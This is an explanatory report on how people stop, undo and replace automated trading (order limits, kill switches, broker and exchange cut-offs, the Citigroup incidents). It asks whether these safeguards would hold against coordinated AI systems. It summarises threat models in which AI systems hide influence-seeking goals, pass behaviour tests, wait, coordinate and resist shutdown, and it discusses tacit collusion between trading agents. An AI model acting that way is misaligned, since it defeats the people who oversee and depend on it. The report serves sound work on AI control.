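# Stopping and Reversing Automated Trading, and Whether the Safeguards Would Hold Against Coordinated AI Systems

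## How automated trading works and why it matters for the control of AI

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price, size or venue of orders with little or no human action on each one. Into the 1990s, people made most trades in US-listed shares face to face on an exchange floor or by telephone, and a specialist responsible for each stock stood ready to quote prices in it. Computers now match buyers with sellers, and software generates most of the orders they match. People can still intervene. A firm can shut off its own programs, and an exchange can halt trading in a stock and cancel some of the trades it has already matched. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have reason to study these controls, because few other parts of the economy have delegated so much to machines and also had to take back control at short notice.

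### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund decides to buy 200,000 shares of a company at about $50 each, or about $10 million in total. A portfolio manager may make the decision, or a model may make it within limits set by a manager. Either way, the fund can still drop the plan at no cost because it has not sent any orders.

The order goes next to the investor's broker, which routes it to a trading centre. This may be an exchange, an alternative trading system (a private venue that matches orders) or a market maker dealing off the exchange, according to an October 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator. Software does nearly all of this work for a large order. One program cuts the 200,000 shares into small pieces, another picks a venue for each piece, and a third rejects any piece that breaches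 limits on price, size or credit. People at the broker set those limits. They can also use a kill switch to cancel everything outstanding and block new orders, or refuse to deal with the client at all. These checks protect the wider financial system as well as the broker. Angel, Harris and Spatt, in *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that the trading firm Knight Capital commissioned, warned of risk to the whole system when thinly capitalised brokers let electronic traders into the market under the broker's name without adequate real-time controls.

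The exchange matches each piece against the order book, the list of all standing offers to buy and sell a stock. Suppose the book holds offers to sell 500 shares at $50.01, 800 at $50.02 and 1,000 at $50.03. An order to buy 2,000 shares immediately takes all of the first two lots and 700 shares of the last, at an average price of $50.021. The exchange's matching software fills the best price first and, in most stock markets, the earliest order first where prices are equal. It applies these rules without checking whether a price makes sense. Liquidity is how much someone can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. This order used up two price levels, which is why the fund does not send 200,000 shares at once. People at the exchange can refuse a member's orders, halt the stock or cancel trades at plainly mistaken prices. A circuit breaker, a rule that pauses trading when prices move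 past a set limit, acts before people have time to intervene.

After a trade is matched, the clearing house steps between the buyer and the seller and guarantees that both perform, so the fund's broker no longer depends on the seller. The clearing house's software nets each member's trades (a broker that bought 200,000 shares and sold 150,000 of the same stock has only 50,000 to pay for) and calculates how much collateral the member must post in case it fails before paying. Staff can ask for more collateral or stop acting for a member in trouble. Pressure at this stage can also affect investors. According to SEC staff, settlement risk led some firms to restrict trading in January 2021. Settlement, the exchange of shares for money, takes place one business day after the trade in the United States. People can cancel a trade in the records until it settles, after which someone has to buy the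 shares back or go to court to reverse it.

Once the broker's program starts, a piece of the order can go from decision to completed trade faster than a person can read its price, but the paperwork then waits overnight. A person can therefore realistically veto individual orders at the beginning and at the end. In between, nearly every block on an order comes from a rule that somebody wrote in advance.

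### Kinds of trading algorithm

The programs that cut up the pension fund's order are execution algorithms. SEC staff (2014), in a review of research on high-frequency trading, describe them as taking institutional orders too large to execute at once without moving the price too much, and feeding them into the market as many small orders over time. A common design aims to match the day's volume-weighted average price, which is the total value of the day's trades divided by the number of shares traded. If 100 shares change hands at $50.00 and 300 at $50.04, that average is $50.03. To stay close to it, the program spreads its buying through the day in proportion to the market's usual volume. If 8% of a normal day's volume falls between 10:00 and 10:30, it aims to buy 16,000 of the 200,000 shares in that half hour. For each slice, it sets a price, how long the order stays live and whether other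 traders can see it. The client has already decided what to buy and how much, so a fault in the program should do limited damage, provided the program correctly counts what it has already bought.

A market-making algorithm continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices rather than completing a client's order. A program that buys 10,000 shares at $49.99 and sells them at $50.01 makes $200. If the price drops ten cents before it can sell, it loses $1,000. The program therefore revises its quotes constantly, and when prices start to jump it has good reason to widen the gap or withdraw. Other people depend on those quotes to trade, so its withdrawal can do as much harm as its errors.

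Other algorithms choose what to buy. Some follow a fixed rule, such as buying one stock and selling a closely related one when their prices drift apart. Others estimate returns with a model fitted to past data. An AI trading agent is a system built on a learned model, often a large language model, that chooses and places trades itself. No parent order caps what it may do, so limits on positions, losses or the money in the account have to be set outside the system.

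High-frequency trading, which relies on very high speed, many orders and short holding periods, includes many market makers and some programs that pick trades. The SEC staff describe it as a large part, but by no means all, of algorithmic trading, and they exclude algorithms that execute large orders. The distinction matters for control because limits on speed would do little to stop a slow program that buys the wrong thing all day.

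### Stopping, undoing and doing without

Reversal power is people's ability to stop an automated system, undo what it did and run the function without it. In a stock market, stopping means that a person or a preset rule halts the flow of orders. It requires somebody who notices the trouble and has the authority to act, and a switch that the system cannot override. Undoing means cancelling trades or restoring earlier positions. This gets harder as time passes, because the other party to a bad trade may have sold the shares to someone who did nothing wrong. Doing without the system means that investors can still buy and sell, or can tolerate not doing so, while the software is off. That takes people who know how to price and match orders, or simpler programs independent of the failed ones, as well as somebody willing to commit money.

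A market can have one of these abilities and lack another. An exchange may be able to halt every stock in a second, but if only the same firms running the same programs can reopen trading, the halt just postpones the decision whether to trust them. The abilities also affect one another. People who cannot do without a system will hesitate to stop it, which uses up the time in which they could have undone what it did.

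### The argument about correlated failure

Trading halts so far have been designed for machines that don't resist being switched off. Two essays from the AI safety literature explain why AI systems that run whole economic functions might resist.

Training a machine-learning system involves trying out enormous numbers of candidate strategies and keeping those that perform well on some measure. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano points out that a strategy aimed at gaining influence would also perform well, because performing well is a good way to get influence. Tests for good behaviour may not weed it out, since passing them would also help it gain influence. In the early years such a system would look like any other useful product, making money for its owners and offering sensible advice, while people handed over more and more functions. At some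 point, he argues, people "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", and these systems would then have more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation.

The protection that several safeguards give together depends heavily on whether their failures are correlated. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten for unrelated reasons, all of them fail together one time in a thousand. If one cause disables all of them, they fail together one time in ten. Dung and Mai say the success of layered protections against misbehaving AI depends on how far the layers' failures coincide. Christiano expects an outside shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, to trigger correlated failures among automated systems. A few systems go wrong, their errors make the shock worse, and other systems then meet conditions they were not trained for.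 People frightened by the breakdown cause further failures. Staying robust to this would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce dependence on the machines, which he says might be very expensive. He also describes a version without visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order, find it ignored, and then discover that their response to the disobedience runs into the same problem.

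That account involves all three parts of reversal power. The ignored order is a failure to stop the systems, the unrecoverable catastrophe is a failure to undo what they did, and people could do without the systems only by making the sacrifices needed to reduce their dependence. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano discussed the last two parts in the context of delegating to a vast workforce of AI systems. He said people would have no other options left and the system could clearly stop them, so over time they would lose the ability to roll the change back.

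In the half of the essay about slower failure, Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that are not. One of his pairs is increasing one's wealth on paper and increasing one's effective control over resources. He imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies. When they try to use the proceeds to change something, the advisers around them manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. A trading system that reports a profit every day would increase its owner's wealth on paper without necessarily increasing their control over resources. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano adds that AI systems that are fast, numerous and expert can make the world hard for people to understand.

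Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He finds some comfort in the fact that developers modify successful systems gradually, so they may settle on roughly the right behaviour before any system is sophisticated enough to pretend to behave well. His more relevant point for markets is that a society good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may be unprepared for a large one. Stock markets improved their safeguards after visible accidents, but they would have no such accidents to learn from if an AI system waited before misbehaving.

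Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems acting together could defeat humanity even if they were no more intelligent than humans. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates of the computing power needed to train and run such a system, he calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is equivalent to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Some copies would have the skills of quantitative traders, who trade using mathematical models, and their earnings could pay for more computers and more copies. In his scenario, the systems would mostly behave well while their numbers grew, avoiding isolated attacks that would fail until they saw a chance to act together.

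Karnofsky argues that unplugging the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but that a large population of them would probably find a way to become safe from shutdown. He adds that a balance of power among rival companies' systems does not help if the AIs share goals that differ from ours and are willing to coordinate. That condition is crucial, but he assumes coordination against humanity for the sake of argument and postpones the question of why AIs would want it. The population figures come from a model of future costs and are as uncertain as that model. The post does establish the narrower but useful point that a plan relying on some AI systems to restrain others needs separate evidence that they would not act together.

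### Accident, herding, collusion and defection

Many trading programs can do harm at once for several different reasons. An accident is an unintended fault, such as a program sending orders its owner never meant to send. Herding is many traders making the same move because they share signals or models, without any agreement. Tacit collusion is rival programs each learning that competing less is more profitable, so customers get worse prices although nobody has made a deal. Coordinated defection is many AI systems deliberately acting together against the people they work for.

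*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, from conflict between agents with different goals and from collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. It lists "homogeneity and correlated failures" under the effects of networks, apart from the agents' motives, and herding fits there. The distinction between herding and defection matters for safeguards such as trading halts, because a pause that lets traders who have merely herded reconsider the price can also give systems that have defected time to prepare.

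### Why trading is the case to examine first

Hammond and colleagues note that groups of advanced AI agents, though still rare, are already trading million-dollar assets, and they recommend that AI safety draw lessons from how regulators have handled financial markets. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and rebounded in under half an hour, as the historical precedent for a gradual loss of control, because the collapse took only minutes but followed a years-long move to automated trading. Its precedent for a sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of 1973, a covertly coordinated defection by the armed forces that an elected government could do little to prevent.

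Coordinated defection by trading systems would combine features of both precedents. Chin describes gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, and sudden loss as the work of a single competent AI. Many agents acting on purpose fit neither description, although the coup resembles this case because it took many officers. The 2010 crash can show how fast an automated market breaks and how people regained control, but it involved no opponent. Evidence about opponents has to come mainly from cases where people attacked markets deliberately.

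Trading is a practical place to start because its safeguards exist in writing and people have used them under pressure. Exchanges and brokers keep time-stamped records of orders and trades, so investigators can reconstruct who stopped what and how long it took. Few other functions that AI systems might take over have anything comparable. Trading is also an easy case in some respects. Trades begin as ledger entries that an authority can cancel, and the main stock exchanges close every weekend, so the economy is used to doing without them for a day or two. Power grids and hospitals have neither advantage. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised a more serious difference, arguing that the armies in its scenarios would be robotic, so AI systems could hold by force what they had taken. Today, no trading program can prevent an exchange's staff from switching off the machines that match its orders.

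## Measuring how much of trading is delegated to machines

If an exchange shut off every trading program, the amount of trading left would depend on how much people still do themselves. Published estimates of that amount vary, partly because they count different things. Some cover only high-frequency trading firms. Others cover every order whose timing, price, size or venue software decides, including a pension fund's order for 200,000 shares once its broker's program starts to split it up. Estimates also depend on whether they count shares or dollars. An order for 10,000 shares at 50 cents and an order for 100 shares at $50 are both worth $5,000, but the first adds a hundred times as much to a count of shares traded.

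### Estimates by market

O'Connor (2025), in *How U.S Liquidity is Being Redefined*, estimates that non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms account for close to 45% of consolidated US share volume, which covers trading both on and off exchanges. O'Connor is head of market structure for the Americas at Liquidnet, a broker that trades on behalf of institutions. Volume averaged 17.1 billion shares a day through August 2025, so 45% is about 7.7 billion shares a day. He does not explain how he sorted firms into the category, and he gives reasons to think the share was unusually high. Volatile prices, thin order books and the patchy presence of institutional investors had all favoured fast firms, and shares priced below a dollar had driven much of the record volume. The figure could therefore fall in a calmer year even if people took back none of the decisions now delegated to machines.

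WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* opens with a higher American figure, just over half of all volume, and puts Europe at 24% to 43%. It doesn't identify who measured either figure or in what year, so neither can show a trend. The European range is probably wide partly because methods differ. One way to measure high-frequency trading is to add up the trades of firms that do little else, which misses a bank with a fast trading desk inside a larger business. Another is to look for orders canceled or changed within a fraction of a second, which includes the bank's desk but also some execution algorithms working for pension funds. Researchers using different methods could report very different shares for the same market on the same day.

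India has better data because its largest stock exchange, the National Stock Exchange, publishes figures on algorithmic trading as a whole. Business Standard's *Trading with machine* (2025) uses them to report that algorithms accounted for roughly 54% of cash share trading by value at the end of February 2025. Most traders in that market are individuals, and until the financial year 2023–24 people, rather than algorithms, still traded most of the value. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, which cites the exchange at second hand, gives 50% for the financial year 2024–25 and 17% for 2010–11. The two recent figures may differ only because 54% is from late in the financial year and 50% is an average for the whole year. The same article puts algorithms at close to 70% of equity derivatives trading, measured by the value of the underlying shares rather than the smaller sums that buyers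 pay for the contracts.

According to Business Standard, automated trading has dominated India's markets for derivatives on shares, commodities, currencies and interest rates for most of a decade. Trading in futures and options there moved to software well before trading in ordinary shares did.

None of these figures covers US futures, the interbank currency market or US Treasury bonds, and the automated share of equity trading is a poor guide to them. In bond and currency markets, clients often ask a dealer for a price instead of trading through an order book, and a person may answer one request while software answers the next. The consultancy BCG estimates in *Rebuilding Asset Management for an AI-First World* that execution remains more manual for roughly 30% to 40% of desk volume at a typical manager that holds several kinds of asset. This is a consultant's approximation for one kind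 of firm, but it suggests that a figure for US shares would overstate how much of a whole investment business runs without people.

### From order sides to trades

Every trade has two sides, a buy and a sell, and the most natural reading of a market share is a share of those sides. Let *s* be the share of sides that come from algorithms, and suppose that sides meet at random. The chance that a person placed any given side is 1 − *s*, so the chance that people placed both is (1 − *s*)². Every other trade has an algorithm on at least one side:

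share of trades with at least one algorithm = 1 − (1 − *s*)²

If *s* is 60%, people place 40% of sides and trade with each other in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of trades. The remaining 84% involve an algorithm, with 36% of all trades between two algorithms and 48% between an algorithm and a person.

Sides do not meet at random. If people dealt only with people, an algorithmic share of 60% of sides would mean that algorithms took part in 60% of trades. If every person dealt with an algorithm, algorithms would take part in all trades. The true figure lies between *s*, the algorithmic share of sides, and twice *s*, up to a maximum of 100%. Trading by American individuals is towards the top of that range, because brokers send many of their customers' orders to market makers whose software takes the other side. O'Connor reports that market makers' payments to brokers for these orders passed $1 billion a quarter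 in 2025. The formula therefore probably understates how often these individuals deal with a machine.

If *s* is 60%, switching off every algorithm would remove at least one party from 84% of trades. Some of the people left without a counterparty could trade with each other, so volume would not have to fall to 16% of its old level. It could reach at most 40%, and only if every human buyer found a human seller at a price that suited both. Even people who have never used an algorithm could find nobody to buy their shares. The table applies the formula to the estimates above.

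| Market | Reported share | What the share covers | Source | Trades with at least one such side, if sides meet at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, 2025 | close to 45% | Non-bank market makers and high-frequency firms, by shares traded | O’Connor | about 70% |
| US shares, year not given | just over half | High-frequency trading | WatersTechnology | just over 75% |
| European shares, year not given | 24% to 43% | High-frequency trading | WatersTechnology | 42% to 68% |
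| Indian shares, 2024–25 | 50% to 54% | All algorithmic trading, by value | Republic World; Business Standard | 75% to 79% |
| Indian equity derivatives, 2024–25 | close to 70% | All algorithmic trading, by underlying value | Republic World | about 91% |

The common claim that algorithms account for 60% to 75% of US equity volume should count as unconfirmed. None of the estimates in the table directly supports that range, and people usually cite it without the measurer, year or definition needed to check it.

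The 60% to 75% range is not absurd, though, and there are at least two ways to arrive at it. High-frequency firms that place 45% of sides would take part in about 70% of trades. If execution algorithms also place between 27% and 55% of the remaining sides, algorithms place 60% to 75% of all sides. People place 25% to 40% of sides if the range is a share of sides, but between 50% and 63% if it is the share of trades involving an algorithm, in which case a market without algorithms would have far more human trading left.

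### Who makes which decision

Software's share of trading volume includes both programs that pick the venue and programs that pick the investment, without distinguishing them. *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), gives a more useful breakdown. It separates AI tools that support staff, for instance by reading trade documents, from models that feed forecasts into a trading system and models that make some of the system's choices. Practitioners most often cited forecasting, but the review doesn't count how many firms use AI in each way. The FMSB is a private body through which banks, fund managers and other firms in wholesale markets agree on good practice. It based the review on discussions with its members, who have an interest in describing their own controls as adequate.

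Software makes nearly all the routing decisions for orders sent electronically. The FMSB notes that routers using this kind of analysis to choose venues and split orders were in many cases already running at scale before the recent advances in AI. Timing is nearly as automated once an order reaches an execution algorithm. In the FMSB's example, a learned model forecasts price and volume, while fixed rules split, schedule and send the orders. For the pension fund's order, the model might forecast that 10% of the day's volume will fall between 10:00 and 10:30, where the historical average is 8%. The rules would then buy 20,000 shares in that half hour instead of 16,000, so the model would change the timing of 4,000 shares without placing any orders itself.

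People keep more control over timing when an order is awkward. Program trading, despite its name, means trading a basket of many shares together, and a fund can either hand the basket to a salesperson at a broker or feed it to algorithms. Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. Equity Program Trading Market Trends* draws on interviews with 249 traders at North American investment firms between January and June 2024. US managers executed 46% of their program trades electronically, up from 35% two years before, so a majority still went through a person. Program trades make up only about 13% of the value these desks trade, and the figures are based on what traders reported, which may differ from their order logs.

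In electronic markets, quoting belongs almost entirely to software. The FMSB works through the case of a dealer who streams buying and selling prices for currencies to clients and trading venues:

1. A large language model reads news, central bank data and analysts' reports and turns them into a signal. It is too slow to set a price, so the dealer keeps it several steps away from the client.
2. Other models use the signal, along with market data and the dealer's own positions, to predict prices, measure risk and estimate trading costs.
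3. Pricing and execution algorithms set the quotes and place the orders. Some of them use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error against a score.
4. Automated checks on price, size and position apply before any trade goes through.

No person approves a quote anywhere in this sequence. Staff decide beforehand how much risk the dealer will take and watch the results afterwards.

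People have kept control longest over choosing what to own. Advisor Perspectives' *Quants With $23 Trillion See AI Takeover Even as They Hold Back* (2023) reported that quantitative investors, who already relied on models, used AI to scan news and find patterns but mostly did not let it allocate money. Three years later, some firms have given research work itself to AI agents. Antoine Forterre of the hedge fund manager Man Group told a derivatives conference in June 2026 that the firm had trained agents to work as quantitative researchers. According to FIA (2026), the futures industry body that ran the event, the agents work alongside human researchers and search 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance.

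Republic World describes a Man Group system in which one agent proposes ideas, another writes the code and a third tests the results. The firm claims the system produced dozens of viable ideas in minutes. Portfolio managers still decide what to do with the ideas, but when they choose from a list that a machine wrote, tested and ranked, they have delegated part of the decision in a way that trading statistics would not show.

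As at the pension fund's broker, people set the risk limits and software applies them to every order. FMSB members place these checks outside the AI models, so a faulty forecast cannot loosen the limit on the orders it leads to. The review finds no AI inside the control layer itself in wholesale markets today, but warns that the risk to the wider market would change if firms put it there.

The FMSB describes human traders as having the final say on intervention, as algorithmic trading rules such as the EU's expect, and it does not foresee firms handing supervision to AI in the near term. Some desks routinely switch their algorithms off. Eden Simmer, who runs equity trading at the asset manager Pimco, says in The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say* that when volatility is high "you shut the machine off and you go to the human".

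That works only if there are enough human traders available. Karim Awenat, who heads macro trading outside the Americas at another asset manager, Invesco, complains in The TRADE's *Automation cannot replace human traders, experts stress* that firms have used automation to push more volume through fewer traders, leaving desks short of staff, particularly juniors. He was arguing for his own profession, but the shortage is a real problem for a firm's ability to reverse automation, because the firm can keep full authority to stop its algorithms while losing the people who could do the work without them.

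### AI trading agents in late 2026

The most quoted adoption figure comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which found agentic AI (systems that carry out a sequence of steps on their own) "in active adoption" among 52% of the financial firms it surveyed. The 52% combines 29% that were running pilots and 23% that had gone further. The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), describes the whole 52% as "experimenting".

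The survey included 203 financial technology companies and 149 traditional institutions, so 52% is about 183 firms. Fintech News reports that the fieldwork took place between October 2025 and January 2026. Partner organisations helped circulate the questionnaire, and firms already interested in AI may have been more willing to fill it in.

Very little of this evidence is about trading. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office work, led by process automation at 79% of firms, and the other was customer support. A lender whose agent sorts loan documents would count towards the 52%. Alexander and Xiao (2026) argue in *An agentic bank?* that claims of adoption should be treated with some skepticism because the term has no settled definition.

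In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Her evidence for current practice is the FMSB review, so both rest on what the same firms told their own standards body and should not count as independent findings. The review went further than the speech, reporting that generative AI was not known to be in direct use for trading.

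The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in April 2026 that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose a systemic risk, though it expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. *AI in capital markets*, from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, treats the large-scale use of AI trading agents as a future development.

Individual investors have moved faster than professionals to delegate trading to AI agents. The US broker Robinhood let technically minded customers connect their own AI agents to its platform in May 2026, and in late September it began offering agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts using the earlier version. That is about 0.5% of the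 customer base, and some of those accounts may not be in use.

A customer tells the agent what to do in ordinary English. The instruction can be as narrow as buying $200 of one stock or as broad as looking for opportunities overnight. The agent trades from a separate account, and the customer can cap how much it trades at a time and choose to approve each transaction. Someone who leaves approval off and gives a broad instruction delegates the choice of investment, the timing and the size. FMSB members generally keep those decisions in separate systems that people supervise. An amateur can therefore delegate more of the trading process than a bank's currency desk does, although with far less money.

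Robinhood also reported nearly 30 million agent actions a day. Roberts describes these as agents "transacting", while finanzen.at's *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (2026) describes them as agents using Robinhood's tools. The second description is much more plausible, because 30 million actions across 150,000 accounts is about 200 per account each day, which is easy to reach if every price check counts but very hard to reach with trades.

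Another broker, Moomoo, expects a much larger share. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute some 20% of its trading volume by the end of the year, though he is forecasting the use of a product his company sells.

Supervisors who survey regulated firms will miss some agents, such as those that individuals build for themselves. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes using an AI coding tool to build a system for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. It estimates probabilities, decides how much to stake, sends the orders and runs around the clock without supervision. He also cites an analytics company's claim, based on a news site's data, that AI agents operate more than 30% of the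 wallets on Polymarket, one of the largest such markets, though a wallet may hold very little money. The article is better evidence that agents are now easy to build than of how many are trading.

*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that professional traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while. These traders are predicting the future of their own jobs, and some managers disagree. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, heads of trading told the trade publication Risk.net that hedging, managing risk positions and bond markets were ripe for automation. One of them asked whether a firm would rather replace ten traders or have eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager to supervise. Such a desk would still have someone who could switch the agents off, but it would have no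 human traders.

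## Stopping one firm's algorithms

A risk manager supervising eight trading agents would have to notice that one of them had gone wrong, decide to stop it and then succeed in doing so. The agent would keep trading throughout. The cost of a runaway program is therefore roughly:

loss = rate of loss × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose a program loses $1 million a minute. If its owners take six minutes to notice, three to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they lose about $10 million. Firms can slow the losses by capping how much a program may trade before anyone has to react. They can shorten the response time with alarms, advance agreement on who has authority to act, and switches that fire automatically.

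The trading firm checks each order before sending it, watches its live orders and can cancel them with a kill switch. If the firm fails to act, the broker that connects it to the market can cut it off, and an exchange can cancel its orders or disconnect it. These controls act on one firm, whereas a circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock or the whole market regardless of who moved the price.

### Limits on orders before they leave

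The main US law is SEC Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access. Brokers must apply their risk checks before the trade, according to *Market Access*, a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers under the SEC. The rule effectively ended the unchecked customer access that Angel, Harris and Spatt had warned about.

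The broker's system must reject orders whose price or size falls outside set limits, and orders that look like duplicates. It must also stop each customer, and the broker itself, from exceeding a total credit or capital threshold. The total threshold is needed because a faulty program can do great damage with orders that look normal. Suppose the program buying 200,000 shares for the pension fund loses count of what it has bought and keeps sending orders for 500 shares at $50. Each order is worth $25,000, so a limit of $1 million per order lets them all through. If the broker has capped the fund at $12 million for the day, its system stops the program at 240,000 shares, leaving the fund with 40,000 shares too many, worth $2 million.

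SEC staff explain in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) that a broker may rely on manual checks only if people handle an order by hand until it is executed. If an electronic system helps to execute it, the checks must be automatic. The checks also cover market makers' quotes. The staff leave the thresholds to each broker's reasonable business judgment, but expect the broker to show why it chose them.

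The European Union's technical standard RTS 6, which the UK kept after leaving, requires firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also test their algorithms under extreme but plausible conditions and assess their own compliance every year, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes.

A limit can be a hard block, which stops an order without letting the trader override it, or a soft block, which shows a warning the trader can dismiss. Soft blocks suit orders that are unusual but often legitimate, but they protect against a slip only if the trader reads the warning.

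### Watching live orders

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. Alerts must come within five seconds of the event that triggers them, so if everything works, the firm should detect a problem within seconds.

Stopping an algorithm can take much longer, as an incident at Citigroup's London trading company shows. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, describes the incident in its *Final Notice* (2024). An exchange noticed abnormal orders from the company at 14:27 one day in May 2021. A program was sending about 600 orders a second for a single stock. By 14:45, Citigroup's support staff had got approval from a trading desk and cancelled the parent order, the large order that the program was splitting up.

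The program had generated 1,066,493 orders by then. At 600 a second, that takes nearly half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange spotted it. Citigroup's own monitors missed it. Four months earlier, the business had asked its technologists to disable some checks that duplicated others elsewhere, and a software bug had also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. The monitors depended on that control to raise an alert.

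### The kill switch

Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires every firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency, at every venue where it trades. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

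The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need a single button covering every kind of asset. It may use several systems and combine switches with written procedures, as long as one decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. This is a sensible concession to firms with many systems, but it makes a fast stop depend on the procedures as well as the switches. If the decision has to reach four desks by telephone, the firm keeps trading until the last desk acts.

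The US Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* includes a question for highly automated firms about what controls they use, and gives kill switches as an example.

A firm has to choose whether a person or an automatic rule triggers the switch. Suppose a mistaken stop costs $100,000 in lost business, while a runaway program loses $10 million a minute and a person needs five minutes to stop it. An automatic switch would save the firm money even if it fired wrongly almost 500 times for each real emergency. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. A market maker's switch is most likely to fire wrongly when prices are jumping, which is when other traders most need its quotes.

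Stopping a single algorithm lets the rest of the firm keep trading, but staff must first work out which one is at fault. Stopping the whole firm avoids that step, though it can interrupt trades that only make sense together. Citigroup had a similar problem in May 2018, when only one of two linked trades went through. A client had asked it to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares of one company at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got an order for two million shares into the closing auction, but they did not see that the exchange had rejected the sale until the auction was over. The purchase pushed the price up, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

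A firm must also decide whether its kill switch should close positions as well as cancel orders. Article 12 covers only unexecuted orders. Once a trade has gone through, the firm owns the shares or owes them, and it can keep losing money even after every order is cancelled. To close positions, the switch would have to send new orders quickly, perhaps through the same faulty software, into a market that the software may already have moved. There is a good case for leaving this to people using a separate system, but the firm then needs those people and enough capital to hold the position while they work.

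Article 12 also does not expressly require a firm to block new orders, although the term "kill switch" usually implies this. Cancelling outstanding orders does little to stop a program that replaces them at 600 a second. Citigroup's staff stopped the trading in 2021 by cancelling the parent order, so no new orders were generated.

Firms also need to know when a switch has been triggered and when it is safe to resume trading. Citigroup's internal auditors warned in June 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic share trading could leave it unable to monitor either properly.

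### Cut-off by the broker or the exchange

If a customer cannot or will not stop its own program, it is up to its broker to stop it. Under the Market Access Rule, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits, so only the broker can raise a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker may buy the software for these limits from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer. These requirements would work against a dishonest customer because they do not rely on the customer's cooperation.

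A broker that trades for itself has no such separation, since it sets its own capital threshold and employs the people who might want to change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of automated quotes about 985 times without the approval that company policy required. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit. The traders were careless and did not know they needed approval, but the limit would have done little to stop anyone on the desk who meant harm.

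In the EU, a companion standard, RTS 7, requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to check prices and sizes before accepting orders. A venue must be able to suspend a member on its own initiative, or at the request of the member, its clearing firm or the regulator. It must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member is technically unable to do so, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. US stock exchanges have similar powers under their own rulebooks. They also offer risk controls, which SEC staff allow brokers to use if the broker keeps direct and exclusive control of them.

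An exchange has data only on its own market. A firm that sends modest orders to a dozen exchanges may look normal on each, even though its combined orders exceed any sensible limit. Only the firm or its broker can add them up.

US futures fall outside the Market Access Rule. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates them, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The original proposal would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges to have specified risk controls, including systems for cancelling orders. It would also have made some trading firms register and given the agency access to their source code, which the industry strongly opposed. The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three Electronic Trading Risk Principles instead, all of which apply to exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate market disruptions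 and system anomalies linked to electronic trading, put every electronic order through its own pre-trade risk controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

The principles let each exchange adapt its controls as technology changes. They also let each exchange decide whether a trading firm must have its own kill switch, so a firm trading on an exchange with weak rules could lack one. The withdrawn proposal would have required firms to have one by law.

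### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

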